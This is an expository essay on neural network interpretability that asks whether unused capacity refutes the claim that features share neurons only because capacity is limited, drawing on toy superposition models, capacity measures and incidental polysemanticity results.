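# Spare capacity and shared representations in neural networks: does one refute a capacity explanation of the other?

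## What neurons share and why limited capacity might explain it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many small units called neurons. An automatic training procedure, not a programmer, determines what each neuron responds to. Researchers who examine trained networks often find a single neuron that responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is limited capacity, meaning that the network has more properties of the input to represent than it has neurons. Yet trained networks also contain parts that appear idle, including neurons that never switch on and connections that engineers can delete with little loss of accuracy. If a network has spare capacity, limited capacity seems a poor explanation for the sharing. Whether that objection succeeds depends on what counts as capacity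 and on whether training can use it.

### Layers, neurons and training

Neurons sit in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and no bias has a total of −2, so its activation is 0. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, written m.

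The weights start random. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on the training examples. For each weight, the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Gradient descent repeats this step, often millions of times. Only the loss guides these changes, so training will give each neuron a single meaning only if that arrangement lowers the loss or lies close to where training began.

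### Features, directions and neurons with several meanings

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". In the simplest case, one neuron stands for one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many such neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, including some that respond to curves at a particular angle. It also describes another neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite that neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle element common to all of them. A neuron that responds to unrelated features like these is called polysemantic. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations,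 English dialogue, web-page requests and Korean text.

A feature can correspond to a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons rather than to a single neuron. A layer's m activations define an arrow in m-dimensional space, and the feature's pattern is a direction in that space. If feature i has direction w_i and strength x_i, the layer holds the sum x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + … over all the features present. A later neuron can read feature i by taking the dot product of this sum with w_i, that is, by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Two perpendicular (orthogonal) directions have a dot product of zero, so neither feature affects the reading of the other. If the directions overlap, the reading of feature i also includes x_j times w_i·w_j from feature j, an error called interference.

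A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. Once a small overlap is acceptable, however, the number of available directions grows exponentially with m. Superposition is the storage of features along overlapping directions from which their values can still be read, typically with more features than dimensions. (Polysemantic neurons and overlapping directions are different things, since perpendicular directions set at an angle to the neuron axes also leave each neuron with several meanings.)

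Olah and colleagues traced one case through the weights of InceptionV1. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They interpreted this as a way for the network to use fewer neurons and keep the rest for more important tasks, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The weights show that a clean feature became a mixed one, but it is a further inference that a lack of neurons caused the mixing. The natural way to study that inference is in a network whose features and width the experimenter controls.

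### A small network with too little room

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built such a network. It is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A table of weights W, with m rows and n columns, compresses it to the m numbers Wx, and column i of W is the direction w_i. The same table with rows and columns exchanged, written Wᵀ, expands the result back to n numbers. A bias b and a ReLU complete the output:

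x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The inputs are artificial and sparse. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The sparsity imitates real data, where most words in a text do not refer to any given famous person and most patches of an image do not contain a dog's head. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature weighted by an assigned importance.

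After training, some features had a dimension of their own, others shared dimensions along overlapping directions, and the rest were not represented, with w_i close to zero. How many features fell into each group depended on sparsity. With five features of unequal importance, two dimensions and dense inputs, the network represented only the two most important features, on perpendicular axes. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, each pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the network kept only the m most important features at every level of sparsity.

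The loss formula accounts for the difference. For an input in which one feature is active at strength 1, the loss (summed over which feature that is) comes to

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|w_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(w_j·w_i + b_j)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the cost of interference. Because the ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, a negative overlap costs nothing on these inputs, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive overlaps as well. Without the ReLU, every overlap costs something whatever its sign, and representing more than m features never pays.

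A network can leave some features unrepresented even when all are equally important. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model on 10,000 identical features, of which 50 were active on an average input. Narrow networks represented some of the features and gave the rest vectors near zero, while wider networks represented all of them. The width at which networks start to represent every feature grows like E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. Here that is 50 × ln 200, or about 265, times a constant of order one. A network with several hundred to a thousand dimensions can therefore have room to represent all 10,000 features, even though it has far too few dimensions to give each feature its own. In all the networks where Guo and colleagues measured it, the number of represented features exceeded the width.

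### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. It has two features and a single dimension to hold them. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and is present with probability p, independently of the other.

One option is to store only the first feature and always report the second as absent. That report is wrong whenever the second feature is present, so the expected squared error is p.

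The other option is to store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. The layer then holds one number, h = x_1 − x_2, and the network reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This is the toy autoencoder with W = [1, −1] and no bias. With p = 0.05, the four possible inputs give the following results.

| Features present | Probability | h | Error if they share | Error if the second is dropped |
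|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Sharing fails only when both features are present. They then cancel and the network outputs neither, which makes two errors. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². Dropping a feature gives an expected error of p, so sharing has the lower expected error for any p below one half. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for dropping a feature.

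The comparison slightly favors sharing, because it assumes that a network that drops a feature always outputs zero for it. The network can do better by outputting the feature's average, p, which reduces the error to p(1 − p), or 0.0475. The crossover then falls from one half to one third, but the conclusion for sparse features is unchanged. The ReLU matters more than this correction, because all of the gain from sharing in this example comes from it. Without it, the best linear readout of h leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, for a total error of p(1 − p), the same as dropping one feature and outputting its average.

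Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size across a grid of sparsities and relative importances and found sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, sharing, and giving it the whole dimension. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* that sharing can be better in larger networks. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube and measured how far a network can reduce its loss below that of one that always outputs zero. The improvement is at most of order pm with perpendicular directions, but reaches order pm³ with overlapping directions and a cube, provided the features are very sparse (p below about 1/m³) and more numerous than m³. Under those conditions, the improvement from sharing is larger by a factor of order m², so the preference for sharing is not just an artifact of gradient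 descent.

### Fractions of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, put a number on how much of a layer each feature takes up. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The value is 1 when w_i is perpendicular to every other direction, and it falls as other directions overlap with it. A dropped feature has capacity 0 by convention. The capacities of all the features add up to at most the rank of W, the number of independent directions among its columns, and so to at most m.

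In the example above, w_1 = +1 and w_2 = −1, so the first feature's capacity is C_1 = 1 / (1² + (−1)²) = 1/2. The second feature's capacity is also 1/2, and the two add up to the one dimension available. Dropping the second feature would give capacities of 1 and 0, with the same total. In the pentagon, each of the five features has 2/5 of a dimension, for a total of two.

This makes sharing a problem of how to allocate limited capacity. Suppose that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss. At the optimum, features that share must then all gain equally from a little more capacity, since otherwise moving some from one to another would lower the loss. A feature important enough to gain more than that even at full capacity gets a whole dimension, and one that would gain less even at zero capacity gets nothing. But a shortage of capacity is not enough to produce sharing. In a model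 with squared activations, Scherlis and colleagues showed that the outcome also depends on the features' kurtosis, a measure of how far their variation comes from rare, large values, which is high for sparse features. If the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve, features of middling importance can share. Otherwise, sharing brings no advantage, and the m most important features take all the capacity.

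### Looking for features in real networks

In a toy model, the experimenter knows the features because they made them. In a trained language model, researchers must estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each entry on the list, called a latent, has its own direction and activation. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the total size of the latent activations, which keeps most latents at zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. The typical latent was much easier to interpret than the typical neuron. But the experimenter sets the number of latents, which ranged from 512 to 131,072 in other runs, so 4,096 is not a count of the layer's features. Shi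 and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

### The pure capacity explanation

The pure capacity explanation is the claim that features share units only because there are too few units to give each feature its own.

Published versions of the claim are usually weaker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls polysemantic neurons a possible "efficient coding strategy under dimension pressure", and Bricken and colleagues call superposition one potential cause of them. The pure version is open to counterexamples because of the word "only", and the toy experiments above don't directly support it. Those experiments concern layers with more features than dimensions, where some features must share dimensions or be dropped. They show that limited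 room and sparse features together can produce sharing, but not whether sharing also arises when there is enough room.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally defined a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They called this definition slightly circular and were not committed to it. It implies that every feature must get its own neuron once the network is wide enough, so the definition is not evidence that features share neurons because a network is too narrow.

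## How spare capacity would count against a capacity explanation

According to the pure capacity explanation, features share units only when a network has too few to give each feature its own. A single network that has enough units, but whose features share them anyway, would refute this explanation. The argument from spare capacity is an attempt to find such a network among ordinary trained ones, and it has four steps.

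1. If features share units only because there are too few units, then features do not share where there are enough.
2. This network has unused capacity.
3. Features in this network share units.
4. So a shortage of units is not the only cause of sharing in this network.

The conclusion follows if "unused capacity" in step 2 means the same as "enough units" in step 1, but often it does not. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 300 features and 10 of the neurons never fire. The layer has unused capacity, but even if it used all 100 neurons, it could not give each feature its own neuron. To show that a layer has enough units, one has to count its features, which is rarely possible outside a toy model.

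A weaker version of the argument needs no count. The 10 idle neurons could take over 10 of the features, which would then stop interfering with the rest. If interference raises the loss, a fully optimised network would not leave those neurons idle. The capacity budget of Scherlis and colleagues makes this precise. At the optimum, features that share all gain the same amount, λ, from a little more capacity:

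−∂L/∂C_i = λ

where L is the loss. If part of the budget is left over, more capacity is worth nothing and λ is zero. Features that share must then have nothing to gain from separation. In the model with squared activations that Scherlis and colleagues analyse, this cannot happen, because the gain from more capacity is 2|w_i|⁴/C_i², which is positive for every represented feature. An optimal network of that type never shares while it has capacity to spare. If another network does both, either training has stopped short of the optimum or the sharing features gain nothing from separation.

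### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

A capacity explanation can make a stronger or a weaker claim about shortage, and different evidence refutes each.

| Role of shortage | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Features share only where there are too few units | Sharing in a network with enough units |
| Sufficient | Features share wherever there are too few units | A shortage without sharing |
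| Contributing | Shortage produces some of the sharing, alongside other causes | Sharing that stays the same when only the number of units changes |

The argument from spare capacity applies only to the pure capacity explanation, which claims that features share dimensions only when capacity is short. The separate claim that a shortage is enough to cause sharing is false, because a toy network with dense inputs drops the features that do not fit. Scherlis and colleagues explain this by how much a feature gains from additional capacity. Dividing a dimension among several features can be the best allocation if those gains diminish as a feature gets more capacity. If the gains increase, the best allocation gives each feature a whole dimension or none, so no features share, however narrow the layer is.

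Sufficiency holds if one counts only the features a network actually represents, but then it follows from arithmetic, because m dimensions hold only m perpendicular directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the superposition hypothesis purely by such a count, which leaves open why a network would represent so many features.

A single network that shares representations despite having spare capacity would not refute the claim that shortage contributes to sharing. Similarly, a lung cancer patient who never smoked refutes the claim that only smoking causes lung cancer, but smoking is still a cause. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) argues that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident in networks with ample neurons, and presents this as a second origin of polysemanticity that does not rule out shortage.

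### A second dimension for the two features

The two-feature example shows when the argument works. In one dimension, sharing had an expected error of 2p², where p is each feature's probability of being present. When p was small, this was lower than the error from dropping a feature.

If the layer has a second dimension, the network can store one feature in each. Its output then equals its input in all four cases, so the expected error is zero. The network could also keep both features in one dimension and leave the other idle, but the expected error would still be 2p². Separate storage is better for every p above zero, so the best network does not share. A network that did share would have an idle dimension and an avoidable error, so a lack of capacity could not explain the sharing.

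The benefit of separating features can be very small, however, when the features are sparse. At p = 0.05, sharing instead of dropping a feature reduces the expected error by 0.045, and separate storage reduces it by a further 0.005. At p = 0.001, the two reductions are 0.000998 and 0.000002, so the second is about 500 times smaller. Other influences on training, such as a penalty on large weights or the randomness of the updates, can outweigh a gain this small.

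### Features that never occur together

The figure 2p² holds only if the features are independent. If both are present with probability q, the loss from sharing a dimension is 2q, because sharing fails only on those inputs. If the features never occur together, q is zero, so one dimension reproduces every input exactly and a second cannot improve on that.

Suppose two dimensions are available and w_1 and w_2 have length 1, with an angle θ between them. The error is zero for any θ from 90° to 180°, because the ReLU removes the negative overlap. The capacity of each feature is 1/(1 + cos²θ), which falls from a full dimension at 90° to half a dimension at 180°. Since the error is zero throughout this range, gradient descent does not move the vectors from one angle to another. If training ends at 180°, the two features share one dimension and the other is empty.

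A bias allows even more features to share dimensions without error. For example, five features with values 0 or 1, at most one of which is present in any input, can be arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions. If each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, the output for a feature that is present is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The outputs for its two neighbors, 72° away, are 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. The values for the other two are negative, so the ReLU sets them to 0. Since two dimensions already represent all five features without error, separating them in a wider layer would not lower the loss.

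The argument from spare capacity therefore depends on the unstated premise that sharing raises the loss. If it doesn't, sharing in a layer with spare units still contradicts the pure capacity explanation as worded, since the layer had enough units to keep the features separate. But it does not contradict the trade-off behind that explanation, between the loss from dropping a feature and the loss from interference. That trade-off predicts separation only where interference raises the loss, and elsewhere it predicts neither sharing nor separation. A counterexample to the trade-off needs a layer with spare units, features that share units anyway, and evidence that the sharing raises the loss.

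Real features are probably neither fully independent nor strictly mutually exclusive, and how sharing affects reconstruction error depends on which features occur together. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, each 120° from the other two. If only one feature is present, a ReLU decoder recovers its value exactly. If all three are present with equal strength, the directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features. They also describe toy models in which features that often occur together have partly aligned directions and help to reconstruct one another, so overlap can lower the error.

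### Overlap that later weights can cancel

Overlap can be free for another reason. The toy autoencoder reads each feature with the same direction that stores it, but the layers of most networks have separate weights for writing and reading. Consider two features stored at 60° to each other:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (1/2, √3/2)

If the next layer reads the first feature with w_1, it also picks up half the value of the second. It can instead read the first feature with v_1 = (1, −1/√3) and the second with v_2 = (0, 2/√3). The products v_1·w_2 and v_2·w_1 are zero, while v_1·w_1 and v_2·w_2 are 1, so each reading is exact whether or not the features occur together. The only remaining drawback is greater sensitivity to noise. Each reading vector has a squared length of 4/3, so random errors in the activations cause a third more variance in the readings than they would with perpendicular directions.

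This correction works for every combination of feature values only if no direction is a weighted sum of the others. That limits it to at most m features, which is when the layer has enough dimensions for all of them. A layer with spare dimensions can therefore contain overlapping directions that do almost no harm, and making them orthogonal during training would bring little benefit.

Whether such a layer exhibits superposition depends on the definition. Elhage and colleagues apply the term when the matrix WᵀW has no inverse. This excludes the pair at 60° but includes a pair at 180°, even if the layer has an unused second dimension. Shi and colleagues require only that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover the values to a chosen accuracy, so both pairs qualify. A report that features are "in superposition" in a wide layer may therefore describe a harmful or a harmless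 arrangement.

### The same resource in the same layer

The word "capacity" refers to several quantities, and a network can be short of one while having plenty of another. Shi and colleagues list seven from this literature. In the table, k is the largest number of features active at once, and "about" means ignoring constants and smaller factors.

| Quantity | Size | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
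| Features per dimension | n/m | How many directions there are for each dimension |
| Feature capacity | C_i, adding up to at most m | How features divide the dimensions |
| Welch bound | √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) | The lowest possible value of the largest overlap between directions of length 1 |
| Linear-access width | About k² log n | The width at which one linear map can read every feature |
| Sparse-recovery width | About k log(n/k) | The width that suffices if the decoder can search for the few active features |
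| Information | m log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits | The number of distinct messages, if activations lie between −R and R and differ by steps of δ |
| Computational capacity | About m²/log m | The number of outputs that a network of fixed depth and precision can compute in certain families of logical tasks |

These quantities can give different answers about whether the same layer has spare capacity. For example, a layer might have 1,000 dimensions and represent 10,000 features, with at most 10 active at once. There are ten features per dimension, so the features cannot each have their own dimension. Yet the Welch bound would allow the largest overlap between features to be as low as 0.03. A decoder that searches for the active features needs a width of about 69 times a constant, which suggests that the layer has ample room. A single linear map needs a width of about 921 times a constant that grows as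 the permitted error shrinks, so the layer may well be too narrow for it. Shi and colleagues accordingly advise that comparisons of capacity count the same resource.

The gap between the width needed to store features and the width needed to compute them is especially large. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute ANDs, where each output is on only if two particular inputs are both on. Storing N on-or-off features takes a number of dimensions that grows like log N, if few are active at once. A network of fixed depth and precision that can be set up to compute any list of N such ANDs needs a width that grows at least like √(N log N). Ignoring constants, a million features would take about 14 dimensions to store and at least 3,700 neurons to compute. The bound covers a family of tasks, and a particular one may need fewer neurons. Even so, a layer with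 plenty of room to store its features may lack the neurons to compute each of them separately.

The unused capacity in step 2 must therefore be the same kind whose shortage is supposed to explain the sharing in step 3. Dead neurons are spare units, removable weights are spare connections, and near-empty directions are spare dimensions. (Whether a network could use any of them is a separate question about its effective capacity.) Transformers, the usual type of language model, illustrate the difference. Each layer contains a block of neurons, the MLP, which reads from a list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its results back to it. In BERT-base, an early transformer, the stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP has 3,072 neurons. A dead neuron in the MLP is not a spare dimension in the stream, so it cannot show that features in the stream had room to separate.

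For the same reason, the spare capacity and the shared representations have to be in the same network. An image classifier that works without most of its weights and a language model with polysemantic neurons are not a counterexample, because the language model might need all of its weights.

### Rotated directions

The premise that features share units is also open to doubt. Researchers usually infer sharing from polysemantic neurons, but a neuron can respond to several features even when their directions are perpendicular. Suppose that two features each have their own neuron, and rotate both directions by 45°:

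w_1 = (0.71, 0.71), w_2 = (−0.71, 0.71)

After the rotation, each neuron's activation depends on both features. w_1·w_2 is still zero, so the features don't interfere, and each still has a full dimension. In the toy autoencoder, the rotation changes neither WᵀW nor the loss.

Whether this example refutes the pure capacity explanation depends on what "unit" means. If a unit is a neuron, the rotated layer refutes the explanation even though it has no dead neurons or removable weights, because it has two neurons for two features and each feature uses both neurons. If a unit is a direction, the features share no units. The argument from spare capacity must use one meaning throughout, so a count of polysemantic neurons supports step 3 only if the explanation is about neurons.

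Rotation can cause interference in layers that apply a function such as the ReLU to each neuron separately. The second feature alone produces the activations (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). This overlaps with the first feature's (0.71, 0.71), so later layers receive interference between the two features. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its neuron axes differ from other directions in a way that makes features more likely to align with them. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so a feature there can lie equally well in any direction. Rotation is therefore a natural explanation for mixed responses in the stream and a weaker one for mixed responses in MLP neurons. It remains possible in an MLP because a privileged basis does not guarantee alignment.

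### What activating inputs show

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often look at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested this method on BERT's final layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen. Both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of 25 neurons and 82% of 33 random directions, but in only 14% of 29 random sets of sentences.

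The patterns changed with the source of the sentences. Among questions from Quora, one neuron responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences it responded to most began with dates, and in novels they described people taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. Across four collections of text, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

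Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations and form clusters, and each collection of text occupies its own region. The most extreme sentences along almost any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and have something in common. A neuron may look as if it has one meaning because the researcher used only one collection, or several meanings because its axis points towards several clusters. However, the experiment is small, and its "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's 768-dimensional stream, where one would expect random directions to look as meaningful as the axes. So it does not establish that MLP neurons are no more meaningful than random directions.

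Spelling is another source of false positives. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about both money and rivers may seem to combine two unrelated concepts when it only detects the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, examined 407 nouns and verbs with several senses in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared MLP activations for the same word in two senses with activations for two different words that had the same meaning. In every model, the shared word produced more overlap than the shared meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions) was 0.117 for the shared word and 0.076 for the shared meaning.

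Ait Hou and Hwa then applied standard polysemanticity scores to sentences containing these words. About 57% of the input pairs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic shared a word form. But when they adjusted the scores for neurons that detect particular words, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer of GPT-2 lost the label, and 10.4% on average across layers. They regard this as a lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. On present evidence, spelling inflates the count of polysemantic neurons but accounts for a minority of them.

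Ait Hou and Hwa found a similar effect in SAEs, where 18–36% of the latents active on these words did not distinguish between senses. At least one of these latents cannot be a detector of any one spelling, because it responded to 232 of the words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa nevertheless interpret it as encoding word form.

A stricter definition would remove some of the doubtful cases. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation alters the model's behavior in connection with both. This excludes neurons whose top examples suggest a pattern that the network never uses, but not rotated features, since changing one neuron in a rotated layer alters the readings of both features. Barez and colleagues also point out that a network may use concepts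 that people have no name for, so a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may be responding to a single unfamiliar property.

### Rival causes in trained networks

Polysemantic neurons could therefore have several causes, only some of which involve a shortage of capacity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists three hypotheses. One is limited capacity. Another is that features have perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons. The third is that noise during training favors storing each feature redundantly across several neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, is one source of such noise. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* proposes a further possible cause, which is that features overlap by chance at the start of training.

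According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much rotation, redundancy and limited capacity each contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained model. Barez and colleagues likewise treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They note that SAEs and similar methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so the success of SAEs does not establish that superposition occurs.

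Without such measurements, polysemantic neurons don't prove a shortage of capacity. A language model with both dead and polysemantic neurons isn't a clear counterexample to the capacity explanation either, because we don't know how many features it represents or whether their directions overlap in a way that hurts performance. An experimenter can find out both in a small artificial network.

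## Shared neurons in small networks with more neurons than features

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, trained small networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Some neurons still ended up representing two unrelated features. They called this incidental polysemanticity because it came from chance overlaps in the random starting weights, which training then strengthened.

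### The network and its loss

The network is a variant of the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. It has no bias, and its m hidden neurons are at least as many as its n features:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

The entry w_ik of the direction w_i is the weight between feature i and neuron k. Every training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1, so the hidden activations for feature i are the m entries of w_i. The network reproduces all its inputs if every direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive dot product.

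The hidden neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative, and one neuron can represent one feature with +1 and another with −1. The network can therefore reproduce its inputs in many ways. It can give each feature its own neuron, pair all the features so that each pair shares a neuron with opposite signs, or pair some features and keep the rest separate.

Training also minimises an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations times a small constant λ. The total loss is

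L = Σ_i [ (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i·w_j)² + λ‖w_i‖₁ ]

where ‖w_i‖₁ is the sum of |w_ik| over all neurons k. The penalty favors directions with few non-zero weights, but it is indifferent between separate and shared neurons. A feature needs one non-zero weight in either case, so the loss is the same. Which arrangement emerges depends on the starting weights and on the course of training.

The penalty is meant to give the neuron axes a special role. Lecomte explained to a reader of the post that a network without it could rotate all its directions freely and would have a non-zero weight between nearly every neuron and every feature. Asking how many features a particular neuron represents would then make little sense.

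### Why one neuron ends up with each feature

Gradient descent changes w_i at the rate

dw_i/dt = (1 − |w_i|²)w_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i·w_j)w_j − λ sign(w_i)

if one drops some constant factors. Lecomte and colleagues describe the three terms as forces. Feature benefit, (1 − |w_i|²)w_i, lengthens w_i until its length is 1. Interference, the sum over the other features, pushes w_i away from any direction less than 90° from it. Regularisation, λ sign(w_i), moves every non-zero weight towards zero at the same speed, however large the weight is.

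The starting weights come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√m, so each direction starts with a length of about 1 and overlaps only slightly with the others. With m at least as large as n, interference is weak at this stage, and the small positive overlaps decay exponentially. The early course of training therefore depends mostly on feature benefit and regularisation. Together they change the size of each weight at the rate

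(1 − |w_i|²)(|w_ik| − θ), where θ = λ/(1 − |w_i|²)

Weights larger than the threshold θ grow and smaller ones shrink. Suppose a feature has only two weights left, 0.8 and 0.6. Once the length of w_i has settled close to 1, θ is approximately 1/‖w_i‖₁, or 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71, so the weight of 0.8 grows and the weight of 0.6 shrinks to zero. The same happens earlier in training with hundreds of weights. As the small ones disappear, ‖w_i‖₁ falls and θ rises, which eliminates the next smallest, until one weight remains.

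Ignoring constants of order one, the number of non-zero weights per feature starts at m, then falls in proportion to 1/(λt)², and reaches one at about t = 1/λ. For 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001, the decline would start around t = 300 and end around t = 100,000. Lecomte and colleagues derived this with interference switched off. In that case, the last remaining weight is the one that was largest at the start.

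### Collisions between two features

Two features, i and j, can by chance start with their largest weights on the same neuron, k. Late in training, when k is the only neuron where both have non-zero weights, their dot product is w_ik·w_jk, and what happens next depends on the signs of those two weights.

If the weights have opposite signs, their product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. There is no interference, so both weights keep growing and the neuron ends up with two features. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision.

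If the two weights have the same sign, their product is positive and interference pushes both towards zero. The push on w_ik has strength |w_ik|·w_jk², and the push on w_jk has strength w_ik²·|w_jk|. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, these are 0.288 on the larger weight and 0.384 on the smaller one. The smaller weight usually vanishes, and sometimes both do. A feature that loses its weight in such a malign collision needs another neuron to represent it.

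### The expected number of shared neurons

These steps lead to a simple estimate. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. The probability that both features in a pair have their largest weight on the same neuron is 1/m, and the probability that the two weights have opposite signs is 1/2. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

The number of pairs grows with the square of n, which is also why two people in a fairly small group are likely to share a birthday.

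256 features form 32,640 pairs. With 256 neurons, about 127.5 pairs collide, about 64 of them with opposite signs. With 4,096 neurons, about eight pairs collide, four of them with opposite signs. Since every feature ends with one non-zero weight, the estimate also determines how many neurons are left with no feature.

| Neurons (m) | Neurons with two features | Features that share | Neurons with no feature |
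|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 32 | 784 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 8 | 3,844 |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with n = 256 features and m neurons, where m ranged from 256 to 4,096. The number of polysemantic neurons was proportional to n²/m, with a constant close to the predicted 1/4. In the trained networks, every weight was either zero or close to 1 or −1, as the analysis assumes.

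The good fit at m = 256 is a little surprising, because counting pairs is crude when three or more features often collide on one neuron. But the formula also follows from a different argument. Each neuron has two places for features, one positive and one negative, so there are 2m places. If features that lose a malign collision end up in a random free place, then n features fill a fraction n/2m of the places. The probability that both places on a given neuron are full is then about (n/2m)², so the expected number of such neurons among all m is about n²/4m, as before.

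Extra neurons reduce this kind of sharing slowly. The expected number of shared neurons falls to one only when m reaches about n²/4, or 25 million neurons for 10,000 features. Lecomte and colleagues conclude that widening a layer is an unrealistic way to remove incidental polysemanticity, although it may remove sharing caused by a shortage of neurons.

### What the result refutes

These networks are the counterexample that the argument from spare capacity requires. The number of features is known and does not exceed the number of neurons, yet some neurons represent two features while others in the same layer represent none. A shortage of neurons cannot explain this sharing, so the pure capacity explanation is false as a general claim about neurons.

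The trade-off between dropping features and tolerating interference survives, because features that never occur together can share a neuron without raising the loss.

The L1 penalty is another limitation. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that penalties on activations are uncommon in practice and are not the main reason why neuron axes matter in modern networks. They suggest looking for the same effect with nonlinear activation functions or layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a layer's activations. Their 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity, so the result does not depend on an explicit penalty.

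### Features that sometimes occur together

A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on the training data, in which no two features occur together. If each feature appeared independently with some reasonable probability, the reader expected far fewer polysemantic neurons, and possibly none after enough training. Lecomte agreed that the assumption matters but thought it was fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together. He expected the same winner-take-all process to dominate in most cases, and agreed that someone should test this.

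A calculation for a single pair suggests that each of them is right about a different range of frequencies. Suppose that two features share a neuron with opposite signs, that a second neuron is idle, and that each feature is present independently with probability p. If w_1 turns by a small angle a (in radians) towards the idle neuron, the expected error falls by about 2p²a², because the change helps only when both features are present. The expected L1 penalty rises by about λpa, because w_1 now has two non-zero weights. For small enough angles, the penalty rises by more than the error falls, so gradient descent turns w_1 back and the features keep sharing a neuron, even though separating them completely would give a lower total loss.

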